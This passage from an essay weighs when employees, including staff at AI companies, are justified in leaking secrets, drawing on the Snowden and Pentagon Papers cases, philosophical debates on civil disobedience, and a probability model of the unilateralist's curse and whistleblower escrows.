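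Someone considering a disclosure ought to weigh the risk that companies will respond by excluding outside evaluators. That risk should not automatically settle the matter, because then a company could silence its evaluators by threatening to exclude them. Companies also have reasons to keep outsiders involved, since customers and regulators trust an outside test more than the company's own. They would probably cut access to the most sensitive material first and keep the arrangement in name, which would be harder for the public to notice than ending it outright.

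### Thirty whistleblowers

Disclosure also harms the whistleblower. Beri and Baker (2026) tried to measure how much in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew thirty cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover fifteen industries, and three involve the NSA. They spent between ninety minutes and three hours on a typical case, mainly reading interviews and press reports.

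Of the thirty whistleblowers studied, 57–67 per cent faced retaliation. The lower figure counts only cases where it definitely happened, and the upper one adds those where the sources did not settle it. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Disclosure harmed the careers of 43–57 per cent, made little or no difference to 23–40 per cent, and helped 17–30 per cent. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their final report to someone outside it. In at least 40 per cent of cases, a lack of trust that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent.

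These numbers describe famous whistleblowers whose disclosures succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. This selection could bias the retaliation figure in either direction. Reporters like stories about persecuted employees, so retaliation may have helped some cases get onto the lists. But a company that punishes someone early and harshly enough may prevent the disclosure, which keeps the case off the lists. Even for describing the lists themselves, a sample of thirty has a margin of error of about seventeen percentage points.

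The shift from internal to external reports is even easier to misread, as evidence that internal channels fail. If an engineer tells a manager about a fault and the manager fixes it, the case doesn't reach the newspapers and the engineer never appears on a list of notable whistleblowers. The study therefore shows that people whose names we know usually ended up going outside, but not how often internal reports work, which is what an AI researcher deciding where to go first would most like to know. The researchers note that a study without this bias towards fame found a similar shift, so the pattern is probably real, though we can infer little from it about how many people never needed to go outside.

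### What made policy move

Newspapers exposed the phone records programme twice. In May 2006 USA Today, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls. Officials would not confirm it, two of the companies denied taking part, and the paper later admitted it could not establish their role. In 2008 Congress protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with surveillance. In 2013 the Guardian published a court order for the records, and within two years Congress had voted to end the programme.

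| Disclosure | Authentic documents | Legal hook | Allies in office | Expiring law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records, 2006 | None published | Weak, since nobody could prove the facts | Few | Not soon | Programme continued |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Yes | None that a court would enforce | A growing number of senators | No | Little change in war policy |
| Phone records, 2013 | Yes | Strong, since Section 215 did not fit the programme | Yes, in both parties | Yes, in June 2015 | Bulk collection ended |
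| Section 702, 2013 | Yes | Weak, since Congress had authorised it | Yes, in both parties | Yes, several times | Congress renewed it twice with modest changes |

Four rows are too few to prove much, and other things changed between 2006 and 2013, including Americans' fear of terrorism. But the documents seem to have mattered most at the start, because they ended the argument about whether the programme existed and gave the ACLU standing to sue. That opening for a legal challenge helps to explain why phone records and Section 702 fared so differently, even though the same person exposed both in the same week. The outcomes also differed partly because officials could show that Section 702 produced valuable intelligence but could not show this for the phone records.

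Wyden and his allies already opposed the phone records programme, so they had arguments ready when the story broke. The war's opponents in 1971 had no expiring law to use as leverage. That January, Congress had repealed the resolution that first authorised the fighting, and Nixon had carried on without it.

A discloser can verify that the documents are authentic and choose ones that point to a broken law. The rest of a leak's effect depends on other people and on timing. The first story based on Snowden's documents appeared almost exactly two years before Section 215 was due to expire, which gave a court time to rule against the programme and made it hard for Congress to avoid a vote.

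## When breaking secrecy is morally justified

A leak can succeed because a statute happened to be about to expire, or do harm because someone was careless with a file. It is reasonable to be glad or sorry about such results, but they are a poor guide to whether the person was right to leak, because nobody could have foreseen most of them.

The philosophers and legal scholars who have written about leaking since Snowden mostly agree that an official in a reasonably democratic country needs a justification for leaking classified information, and that sometimes there is one. They disagree about what makes leaking wrong. This disagreement matters for AI companies because an employee who leaks from a company may not be committing the same wrong.

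### What is wrong with leaking state secrets

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas examines and rejects three obvious explanations of why leaking is wrong: that the leaker breaks a promise, betrays the country or does harm.

Delmas argues that the moral weight of a promise depends on what was promised. A gangster who promises his boss to keep quiet about a murder, for example, has no duty to keep quiet. Defenders of secrecy can reply that an official's promise is supposed to stop the official from weighing the reasons at all, just as a soldier who obeys only the orders he agrees with is not really under orders. Delmas answers with the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee's argument that the written rules of a job never fully capture the responsibilities that make the job worth having, and that those responsibilities should come first when the two conflict.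 Delmas does not claim to have proved this, but she needs only the weaker claim that breaking a promise of secrecy is sometimes justified, which is hard to deny.

Disloyalty also fails to explain why leaking as such would be wrong, because people can do good or harm whether or not they are loyal to their country. Harm doesn't explain it either, because only some leaks endanger people. Officials also complain that leaks damage public trust. Delmas agrees, but sees little reason to regret the loss of trust in an institution that did not deserve it.

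Delmas argues that leaking is a kind of vigilantism. Ordinary vigilantes take over policing, which citizens have handed to the state. Leakers engage in what she calls "political vigilantism" when they cross the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how officials use their power. In a democracy, citizens set those boundaries collectively through elections and laws, so a leaker overrides a decision that belonged to everyone. Citizens under a tyranny make no such decision, which is why people don't expect Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to justify writing about the Soviet labour camps.

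The political theorist Rahul Sagar has a similar worry. In *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015), he writes that the leaker breaks the law on behalf of citizens who never asked him to, so "his actions must be correspondingly modest". He adds that a leak can take a choice away from the public. If American voters learned from a leak that the NSA was listening to German leaders, and approved, they could no longer have the surveillance they wanted because the Germans would know about it too.

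This is a good argument against revealing how an agency spies on foreign governments, but not against revealing the phone records programme. Congress could have kept that programme after the Guardian exposed it, and chose to end it.

### Must the government have broken the law?

Sagar does not trust officials to police their own secrets. In his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that Congress and the courts cannot do it either, because they depend on the executive for both information and expertise. An independent panel would not solve the problem, since citizens could not see its evidence and would have no good reason to trust it. That leaves leaks, which he calls "bitter medicine". Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review that shares the book's title, quotes the five conditions that Sagar sets. A disclosure must:

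- reveal an abuse of public authority
- rest on clear and convincing evidence
- pose no disproportionate threat to public safety
- be as limited in scope and scale as possible
- be made publicly, except that a leaker who exposes gross wrongdoing may stay anonymous

Sagar thinks leaking should remain illegal even when it meets all five conditions, because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. The press critic Jack Shafer, reviewing the book in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), found the conditions too impractical and restrictive.

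They are also open to interpretation. Aftergood, who campaigns against excessive secrecy, thought that Snowden had met most of them and perhaps all. Sagar thinks Snowden failed to meet them, because Sagar defines abuse as a violation of law and all three branches of government had approved the programmes. He also objects that Snowden revealed far more than a debate about Americans' privacy required, including "backdoors" in commercial software that the NSA used for spying abroad. He adds that Snowden and Greenwald resisted the custom of hearing the government's objections before publishing.

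William Scheuerman, another political theorist, replied in *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015) that Sagar had ignored Snowden's main claim, that the surveillance was illegal. Snowden was right about the phone records programme, which the Oversight Board and a federal appeals court had both found illegal by the time Sagar's essay appeared. Scheuerman's reply is much weaker for Section 702, whose core the Board found lawful. Sagar comes close to conceding the point about phone records, since he allows that a lack of public debate might have justified revealing that the programme existed.

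In June 2013, though, Snowden could not know how those reviews would turn out. He had strong evidence of what the NSA was doing and a reasonable argument that it was unlawful, but judges sitting in secret had repeatedly approved it. Requiring that the exposed conduct be illegal is meant to keep the leaker's private opinions out of the decision. But when the law is in dispute, the leaker has to predict how a court will rule, which leaves nearly as much room for private judgment as a moral test would. The requirement would also exclude much of the Pentagon Papers, because most of the deception they recorded was not a crime.

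Delmas proposes a wider test, under which the government must be hiding either serious wrongdoing or "programs and policies that ought to be known and deliberated about". The public's ignorance can therefore be the problem even when the government is hiding nothing wrong in itself. For example, the files Manning leaked included counts of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. There was nothing wrong with counting, but the White House had denied having the figures. Delmas thinks Ellsberg, Snowden and Manning all pass this test, though she thinks Manning should have taken more care to protect people named in the cables.

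Delmas's critics can ask why a leaker should decide what the public ought to know, when voters elect a government partly to make such decisions. Delmas answers that past leakers have mostly exposed things that almost everyone agrees should have been public. She also argues that the risk of misguided disclosure is "next to null" if a leaker tries lawful routes first and takes care over harm. That seems much too optimistic, since a patient and careful person can still be wrong about an important fact.

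Eric Boot, a political philosopher, takes a position between them. He accepts that a leaker of classified information breaks a promise, neglects the duties of a role and disregards the democratic division of power, but thinks that the public interest in learning about grave government wrongdoing can outweigh all three. The public interest here means what citizens need to know to hold a government to account, so a minister's love affair would rarely qualify. *Leaks and the Limits of Press Freedom* (Boot 2019) points out that philosophers had neglected journalists, although a whistleblower can seldom inform the public without them. Bringing in an editor partly answers the question of who decides, because a second person with different incentives has to agree that the material matters. But Manosevitz, in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book in a CIA journal, stresses that nobody elected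 or appointed the journalists either.

### Must the leaker complain first?

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in his 2018 essay *Just and Unjust Leaks* that to count as a civil disobedient, a whistleblower must first have done her best to persuade people inside the government. Ellsberg, who lobbied senators and urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, comes close to meeting this condition, but Snowden does not.

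Delmas waives the requirement to try lawful channels first if doing so would be useless or would backfire. She defends Snowden by citing the NSA staff who had complained before him, and says he had solid reasons to expect arrest before he could warn anyone. Their treatment doesn't fully support that claim, because prosecutors charged only one of them, Drake, who had also talked to a newspaper.

Pozen (2019), a law professor, argues in *Edward Snowden, National Security Whistleblowing and Civil Disobedience* that complaint procedures suit misconduct by particular people, which an agency can correct quietly, but are little use against a programme that the agency's own leaders authorised. He finds "something faintly ridiculous" in the idea of Snowden taking his objections to the NSA's inspector general.

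But a complaint also gives somebody who knows more a chance to tell the employee that they have misread a document or missed a safeguard. This is worth having even when there is no hope of changing the policy, and Snowden went without it. So the requirement to complain first should probably depend on how risky it is to ask. An employee who can ask a well-informed colleague without losing the ability to disclose later has little excuse for not doing so.

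### Names, punishment and civil disobedience

The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change law or policy. Those who practice it give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which shows "fidelity to law". Scholars have written extensively about whether Snowden fits this description.

In *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, Scheuerman (2014) argued that Snowden made a detailed constitutional case against the NSA, and that a person who submits to a secret or irregular trial may be helping the state to undermine the law. He also argued that the Obama administration should show Snowden clemency because no independent global court existed in which Snowden could defend himself.

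In *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, Brownlee (2016) accepts that Snowden plainly fails Rawls's test for civil disobedience, since he gave no warning and fled, but she thinks the test is flawed. Had Snowden given notice, officials would have stopped him. Accepting punishment is also an unreliable sign of respect for the law, because some people go to prison for the publicity and others avoid it because they think the penalty is unjust. She defines civil disobedience more broadly, as a restrained, conscientious breach of law that communicates opposition to a law or policy and a wish for lasting change. She judges that Snowden's actions fit this definition and were morally justified, because nobody should let policy erode personal privacy without informed public consideration.

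Scheuerman's *What Edward Snowden can teach theorists of conscientious law-breaking* objects to accounts that rely on moral claims alone. According to its abstract, people who break the law for reasons of conscience should have political and legal arguments as well as moral ones. A legal argument can persuade citizens who do not share the leaker's morality, but an AI researcher who has found a hazard that no law prohibits would have trouble making one.

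Pozen lists six features that theorists have required of civil disobedience, including those already mentioned, and finds that Snowden neither clearly has nor clearly lacks any of them. Some of the features don't fit the disclosure of secrets. One former Supreme Court justice held that protesters should break only the law they object to, but Snowden objected to surveillance, and breaking the rules on it would have meant spying on more Americans than they allowed. Hannah Arendt thought civil disobedients act only as members of a group, but someone who tried to recruit a group inside the NSA would probably soon lose their job. Pozen also notes that calling Snowden a civil disobedient does not settle whether he was justified. It seems more useful to ask what giving one's name and being willing to face punishment contribute to the justification.

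Walzer thinks leakers should act under their own names and the state should punish them, with lighter punishment for exposing worse operations. He argues that fear of punishment makes people think hard before they leak. Aftergood suggests that Snowden's flight from trial was arguably a worse breach of faith than breaking his non-disclosure agreement. Both views assume that a court would hear the leaker's reasons, but Ellsberg's judge stopped him from explaining his to the jury.

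Accepting punishment is also no evidence that a person is right, however sincere they are. If someone published a bomb design, their willingness to go to prison for it would not make the publication any less dangerous.

Delmas disagrees with Walzer about anonymity. She would permit it because leakers face such severe consequences, and cites the burglars who exposed the FBI's spying on dissidents and hid their identities for forty years. The main drawback is that the public cannot examine an anonymous leaker's motives. This hardly matters if others can authenticate the documents and their significance is clear without explanation, as it was with the Verizon order, but it matters much more if readers have to rely on the leaker's interpretation.

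### Judging a leak afterwards

Walzer describes whistleblowing as moral risk-taking. A whistleblower acts alone and under uncertainty, without the advisers who help officials think about consequences, and the public cannot tell whether she is, in his phrase, "a good worrier". Even if she follows her conscience, her fellow citizens have to judge her, and they can do so only after the fact.

By this standard Ellsberg did well, because most Americans seem to have come to think he was right. Snowden's result is mixed. Walzer approves of his choice of the Guardian and the Washington Post but faults him for talking to the South China Morning Post, which Snowden had no reason to think cared about American democracy. Walzer thinks Manning chose worse by giving the cables to WikiLeaks.

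Under this approach, the verdict comes too late to help the person deciding, and it may depend on luck. Walzer is also vague about who belongs to the jury, since he would count only "those who are paying attention".

Two political scientists criticize Walzer from opposite sides in *Too Many Leaks*, an exchange that Foreign Affairs published later in 2018. Peter Feaver thinks Walzer is too lenient, because a leaker puts her own judgment above the constitutional system. He argues that if Snowden really did a public service, he should come home and let the courts take that into account. Allison Stanger thinks Walzer is too strict for a period in which, as she sees it, the executive flouts the law and Congress fails to check it. Walzer replied that even then people must judge leaks case by case. He is surely right, but this does not tell a potential leaker what to do.

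### The leaks that officials want

All the arguments for obedience assume that the secrecy rules are really in force. Pozen's *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) disputes this. Senior officials constantly give secrets to reporters to win support for a policy or try out an idea. Reporters and foreign governments would discount these leaks if they knew that all of them were approved, so the government benefits from a steady supply of unapproved leaks that makes the approved ones credible. It therefore condemns leaking in general but prosecutes very few people for it. Feaver, who dislikes leaks, agrees that officially sanctioned "benign leaking" accounts for more anonymous quotations than unsanctioned leaking does.

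When officials leak secrets themselves, they weaken the appeal to obedience, because they cannot easily claim that secrecy is a democratic decision while ignoring it when it suits them. Their leaks do not give everyone else permission to do the same. A cabinet secretary who briefs a reporter may have the authority to release the information, and has usually heard from people who know what could go wrong. The argument best supports the claim that punishment is unfair when it depends on whether the leak pleased the leaker's superiors.

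### A company that nobody elected

Delmas regards usurping democratic authority as the central wrong in leaking government secrets, and she distinguishes government whistleblowing from the corporate kind. That wrong is largely absent when an employee discloses a private AI company's test results, because the company has no electoral mandate.

The democratic argument against leaking still has some force when the secret belongs to an AI company. Elected legislators wrote the trade secret laws, and California's legislators chose which warnings from AI staff to protect. A researcher who goes to a newspaper disregards those choices. But the legislators only gave companies the legal means to keep secrets. They did not decide that the public should never see a particular test result, and the company could publish it without asking anyone. If the government classified the result, the democratic argument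 would apply almost as strongly as it does to national-security leaks.

Sagar's reason for tolerating some leaks also applies to companies, perhaps more strongly. He thinks overseers fail because they depend on the people they oversee for information. Congress has cleared staff and a right to briefings from the intelligence agencies, whereas officials learn about a frontier model mostly from what its developer must report or chooses to share.

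His demand for modesty still holds, because nobody appointed the researcher to protect the public, and a careless disclosure can endanger people who had no say in it. The company's managers are in much the same position when they release a hazardous model, since the people at risk did not choose them either. This gives the researcher a reason to tell those people about the hazard, but not to take over the managers' decisions about everything else.

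AI staff have also made promises, usually freely and for very good pay. Sagar says an official who conscientiously objects to a policy should resign because, unlike a conscript, he volunteered. That is reasonable advice for an employee who merely wants no part in the work, but it does little about a hazard, since resigning leaves the model in place and removes one of the people who objected to it. Still, an employee who resigns can often say publicly that the company's safety work is inadequate without revealing any secret, and should consider whether that would be enough.

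A promise of confidentiality covers many things, and an employee may have good reason to break it over a concealed hazard but none to break it over the training method. A company that recruited people by promising to put safety first and then ignored its own safety framework has a weaker claim on their silence. Their colleagues may still be owed confidentiality, because they spoke openly in meetings trusting the people in the room. The leaker should protect them where possible, for instance by removing the names of junior staff.

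A leak from an AI lab can also do harm by helping its competitors. A company's lost profits count for much less than a soldier's life, but a rival that learns something useful may catch up and take less care, which could increase the danger the leaker fears. AI labs also hire from each other, so a leaker may hold shares in a competitor or have a job offer from one. Walzer warns that whistleblowers sometimes act for profit or publicity. An AI leaker with a financial interest ought to declare it, at least to the journalist or official who receives the material.

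Companies, like governments, can undermine their own secrecy rules. If managers tell reporters about an unreleased model's strengths but forbid staff to mention its failures, they are using confidentiality partly for marketing, and the rule deserves correspondingly less deference.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Ellsberg and Snowden revealed what officials had already done, and authentic documents were enough to prove it. An AI researcher will more often be warning about something that might happen. The theories allow for such warnings only in passing. Jubb's definition of whistleblowing, which Slavkovik and colleagues quote, includes wrongdoing that is "anticipated". *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, by Kumar and Santoro, covers private organisations as well as public ones, and misconduct that poses even a "potential danger to the public interest". Neither explains how much evidence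 such a warning needs.

One approach is to compare expected harms. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody discloses, *r* the fraction of that probability that disclosure would remove, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the expected harm from disclosing. Looking only at consequences, disclosure is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a researcher thinks that releasing a model has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that a leak would reduce this chance by a fifth. The leak would then save two lives in expectation (0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000), and is worthwhile only if it does less harm than that. If the chance were 10 per cent, the leak would save twenty. Competent colleagues could easily differ by a factor of ten about such a probability, so whether the leak is justified may depend on the estimate that the researcher is least able to defend.

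The formula is still useful, mainly because it includes *r*. People convinced that a danger is serious tend to forget to ask whether disclosing it would help. But the formula is not enough on its own, because a large enough *H* will justify leaking on almost any suspicion, just as Judge Warren's comparison of risks in the hydrogen bomb case could justify suppressing almost anything.

A researcher's warning can contain both facts about the past and predictions. Documents can prove what a test produced, and what the managers knew and decided, to Sagar's standard of clear and convincing evidence. The researcher may also predict that the same behaviour would appear in ordinary use and that the company's safeguards would fail to stop it. To support these predictions, the researcher needs the test conditions, the runs in which nothing went wrong, the best argument from colleagues who disagree,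 and preferably the opinion of a qualified outsider.

A researcher can often avoid relying on the predictions. "The company measured this risk and told the public something else" is a smaller claim than "this model will kill people", and is much easier to prove. It also fits Delmas's test, which allows that people may be entitled to know about something before anyone has shown that it is wrong. A person whose neighbour stores explosives has a right to know about them even if the explosives will probably never go off. If the company has told no lies and broken no rules, the researcher has only the forecast to rely on, and that forecast should have to be considerably stronger.

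How strong the evidence must be should also depend on who receives the warning. If a researcher takes a mistaken forecast to a regulator in confidence, investigators waste some time. If a newspaper publishes the same forecast, nobody can withdraw it, and the next warning may get less attention. It seems sensible to approach a regulator on reasonable suspicion, but a reporter only with much stronger evidence.

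Walzer's method of judging disclosures afterwards works badly for forecasts. After Robert MacLean's disclosure about the air marshals, members of Congress protested and the agency reversed its plan within a day. No hijacking followed, but nobody can say whether he prevented one or none was coming. Similarly, a researcher who correctly estimates a danger at one in twenty will look like an alarmist nineteen times out of twenty. Citizens have to judge such a person on what he or she knew when speaking, so they need to see the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

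A researcher who predicts that a release will cause harm usually has time to raise the concern internally first. If the release is three months away, the researcher has less excuse for skipping internal channels than someone who has discovered a harm in progress, though the excuse is much better if the release is tomorrow.

### Conditions in common and in dispute

Most of these writers would accept some form of the following conditions for a disclosure by an official. The same conditions apply to disclosures from AI companies with little change.

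- The material concerns something serious that the people affected have a strong claim to know.
- The leaker has good evidence, which others can check.
- The disclosure reveals no more than it needs to, and the leaker takes care to protect people it could endanger.
- The leaker chooses recipients who can act on the material and are likely to handle it responsibly.
- The leaker tries lawful channels first if they have a realistic chance of working.

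Four further conditions are in dispute:

- **A broken law.** Sagar requires one, and Delmas and Walzer do not. Requiring one for AI companies would rule out warnings about most lawful hazards, however grave.
- **Channels that look hopeless.** Walzer expects the leaker to try persuasion inside anyway, while Delmas and Pozen would excuse someone like Snowden.
- **The leaker's name.** Walzer insists on it, Sagar makes an exception for gross wrongdoing, and Delmas allows anonymity more generally. A name is worth more when the warning is a forecast, because readers have to trust the forecaster.
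- **Punishment.** Walzer thinks a leaker should accept it, and Brownlee and Delmas disagree. For AI staff the question is usually whether to accept dismissal and a lawsuit.

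## The risk when many insiders each decide alone

An insider can apply all these conditions honestly and still misjudge whether a disclosure would do good. If many people hold the same secret, the one most in favor of disclosing it decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names this problem the *unilateralist's curse*, the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone.

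The three Oxford researchers compare this risk to an auction. When bidders have to guess what an oil field is worth, some guess too high and others too low, and the highest guesser wins and usually pays too much. Similarly, a group of insiders can leak too much even if none of them is selfish or biased, because the insider with the most favourable estimate of a leak's value can make it alone.

Bostrom and colleagues give the possible example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told other physicists, and by their account this started the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

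### A simple model

Suppose a leak has a true value *v*, which is positive if the leak would do more good than harm. Each of *N* insiders estimates *v* with an independent, normally distributed error of spread *s*, and anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold *t* leaks. The secret stays secret only if every insider's estimate falls below the threshold, so the chance of a leak is

1 − Φ((t − v)/s)^N

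where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the chance that a normally distributed error falls below a given number of spreads. The table takes *s* = 1, a harmful leak with *v* = −1 and a beneficial one with *v* = +1. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these quantities for a real leak.

| Insiders | Threshold | Chance of the harmful leak | Chance of the beneficial leak |
|---|---|---|---|
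| 1 | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 0 | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 21% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% | Over 99.9% |

Each of the ten insiders is as good a judge as the single one, but together they make the harmful leak five times as likely. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the risk of a harmful leak from 82 to 21 per cent. It prevents almost no beneficial leaks, because only one of the ten has to meet the higher threshold. A lone insider using the same threshold would withhold half of the beneficial leaks.

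The right amount of caution therefore depends on how many other people could act, which an insider often does not know. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if initiatives are as likely to be bad as good, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 for two people to 1 for four.

The curse matters less for disclosures that are obviously terrible. If *v* were −3, ten insiders with a threshold of 0 would produce a leak only about 1 per cent of the time. It matters most when the harm is moderate or hard to see, as it may be with a harmless-looking technical appendix.

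Splitting up information reduces the number of people who could leak a given document, but it also makes each of them a worse judge. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* notes that one person can then seldom see the whole of a potential harm. If that doubled the spread of their errors, ten insiders with a threshold of 0 would make the harmful leak more than 97 per cent of the time.

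### Deliberating, voting and deferring in secret

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest several ways to do this, but secrecy hinders most of them.

The simplest remedy is for the insiders to pool what they know. If ten of them averaged their estimates, the harmful leak would look beneficial less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But need-to-know rules limit who may discuss a secret, the insiders may not know who the others are, and anyone who asks whether a document ought to be public may soon be questioned by the security department. An insider can more safely ask a cleared colleague whether the document means what it seems to mean. This would catch many mistakes of fact, though colleagues who agree on the facts may still disagree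 about whether the public should know.

A vote would also work well. Among eleven insiders with a threshold of 0, a majority would approve the harmful leak about 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with an 85 per cent chance that at least one would leak it if each acted alone. Insiders can hardly organise a vote on breaking the law, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one. An insider would disclose only if they thought most of the people able to disclose would approve.

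They admit that Ellsberg would probably have lost such a vote. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. The result might change if everyone the war affected could vote, but they could not vote on a secret without hearing it. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest a way round this. The insider imagines that outsiders know the secret, and asks whether they would vote to release it in the real world, where they do not know it. This is a sensible question to ask about the Verizon order, but it is easy to abuse because the person who wants to leak decides what the imagined voters think.

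Another solution is to let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a rule that only the tallest insider may act. This removes the curse because only one person's error counts. An inspector general or a congressional committee can fill this role more credibly. But the person in charge may be biased, as the published paper acknowledges. Transformer points out that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Insiders could instead defer to the secrecy laws, but if everyone obeyed them, they would stop beneficial leaks along with harmful ones.

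Finally, an insider can correct for the curse without consulting the others, much as a sensible bidder offers less than the object seems to be worth. A leak makes a difference only if nobody else would have leaked, so the insider should ask what to believe about the document if everyone else who saw it had decided against disclosure. They may have noticed something the insider missed.

This reasoning works only if the others examined the same evidence and made up their own minds. Ellsberg, for example, could learn little about the contents of the Pentagon Papers from the refusals of senators who had not read them. The reasoning also fails if everybody uses it to stay silent whatever they have seen, since their silence then carries no information. The 2013 draft notes that the best rule may involve chance. If a signal in favour of acting is right only 75 per cent of the time, each person should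 sometimes ignore it, and more often as the group grows.

### Waiting for a second person

In an information escrow, people give sensitive information to an intermediary who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a victim of harassment whose complaint goes to the authorities only if someone else accuses the same person. The paper suggests that escrows could also work for whistleblowing.

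Psst, a nonprofit, opened such a service for technology and government insiders in January 2025. Depositors can ask its lawyers to do nothing unless someone else raises a similar concern, Time reported. If that happens, the lawyers can put the two people in touch if both consent. Otherwise the lawyers speak to each person separately without revealing the other's identity, according to Psst.

In the model, with ten insiders and a threshold of 1, requiring two people cuts the chance of the harmful leak from 21 to 2 per cent, and the beneficial leak still happens 99 per cent of the time. But an escrow is meant to make people more willing to come forward, and they may do so on weaker grounds. If the threshold fell to 0, the harmful leak would happen 49 per cent of the time even with two people required, compared with 21 per cent when ten people act alone with a threshold of 1.

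An escrow also doesn't count the people who think disclosure would be a mistake, because they never make a deposit. Two depositors from the same team may share a misunderstanding. The lawyers are a further check, since a match leads to legal advice and not automatically to publication. Lawyers could not easily do this for state secrets, because giving classified documents to a lawyer without clearance may be a crime.

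### Whether insiders are already too cautious

Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, thinks the usual problem is too little disclosure. Several employees may share a concern and never find out about each other, because nobody wants to go first. If she is right, telling insiders to conform could make the problem worse.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most contemporaries opposed. In their 2013 draft, they call it embarrassing that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and they offer two explanations for why defiance seems to have done good. Humanity may have been lucky, in which case people should adopt the principle now. Or the curse may have offset people's excessive tendency to obey, in which case removing only the curse would do harm.

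*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the second view. It lists forces that already hold people back, including conformity, loyalty to friends, and punishments that range from lost promotions to prison. A general principle of conformity would add to them. According to the post, people who oppose an action should instead argue from its specific harms. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already instinctively conform about the right amount.

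Punishment raises the threshold for leaking, since someone who expects five years in prison will leak only if the benefit looks large. But it does not raise everyone's threshold equally, and the least cautious person affects the risk most. The harmful leak is 21 per cent likely if all ten insiders have a threshold of 1, but 32 per cent likely if one of them has a threshold of 0 because he is rich or thinks nobody will catch him.

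Insiders may also stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in which one player divided a pot of money, and only that player and one or two insiders knew how big it was. If the pot was small, insiders gained by revealing this, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. If it was large, they had only altruistic reasons to reveal it. Close to 60 per cent of insiders spoke up when their choice was decisive. In an earlier version of the paper, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, insiders who stood to gain money did not leave it to others to speak up, but those with nothing to gain often did. The result is only suggestive, because a laboratory game doesn't put anyone's freedom or friendships at risk.

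This kind of reluctance is a poor remedy for the curse, because it prevents good leaks as well as bad ones. Suppose ten insiders, each with a threshold of 0, became so reluctant that the harmful leak was no more likely than with one insider. If reluctance reduced each insider's chance of making either leak by the same proportion, the beneficial leak would happen only about 61 per cent of the time. A higher threshold does much better, because it mainly stops people who see only a small benefit.

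The best evidence that insiders can be too cautious may come from 1964, when no one leaked President Johnson's plans to escalate the Vietnam War. By that September, Ellsberg had a drawer full of top secret documents showing these plans, which contradicted what Johnson was promising voters. In a 2011 essay on Common Dreams, Ellsberg wrote that "scores of other officials" had the same information, and that the war might never have happened if any of them had disclosed it then.

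He cannot know that. But suppose the disclosure was worth +1 and sixty officials could have made it. For there to be an even chance that all of them stayed silent, each would have had to require an estimated value of about 3.3 before leaking. A more natural explanation for the silence is that hardly any of them considered leaking, so the number of people with access can greatly overstate the number who might act.

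### What a colleague's silence is worth

The curse depends on the assumption that everyone is judging the common good. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that this was untrue of the Pentagon Papers, since most of the people who kept them secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Ellsberg made a similar point about officials who stayed silent before the invasion of Iraq. "Many people didn't ask themselves that question," he told WNYC Studios. When insiders stay silent without judging the common good, their silence is weak evidence that disclosure would do harm.

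Insiders also share incentives. Ellsberg has written that the most dangerous national security practices generally reflect the priorities of top officials, such as winning re-election or avoiding blame for past decisions. Their subordinates want those officials to promote them. The 2013 draft raises a related worry that the principle would help already powerful groups stick together. For example, a criminal cartel is less dangerous if any member might defect.

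In the extreme case, ten insiders who all make the same error behave like one person. The harmful leak is then much less likely than the model predicts for ten, but a threshold of 1 also suppresses half the beneficial leaks. Someone who finds nine colleagues opposed to a disclosure should therefore ask how they reached that view. Nine people who repeat what their manager told them provide only one independent opinion, fewer than three people who studied the evidence separately.

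Shared errors can also make insiders too willing to leak. A company may recruit its safety staff partly because they worry about AI, and they may then overestimate a danger together, so even a majority vote among them would be unreliable. One commenter on the LessWrong post advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This advice seems right where people can follow it, because a group that discourages private doubt has fewer independent opinions to combine.

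### Where society already has safeguards

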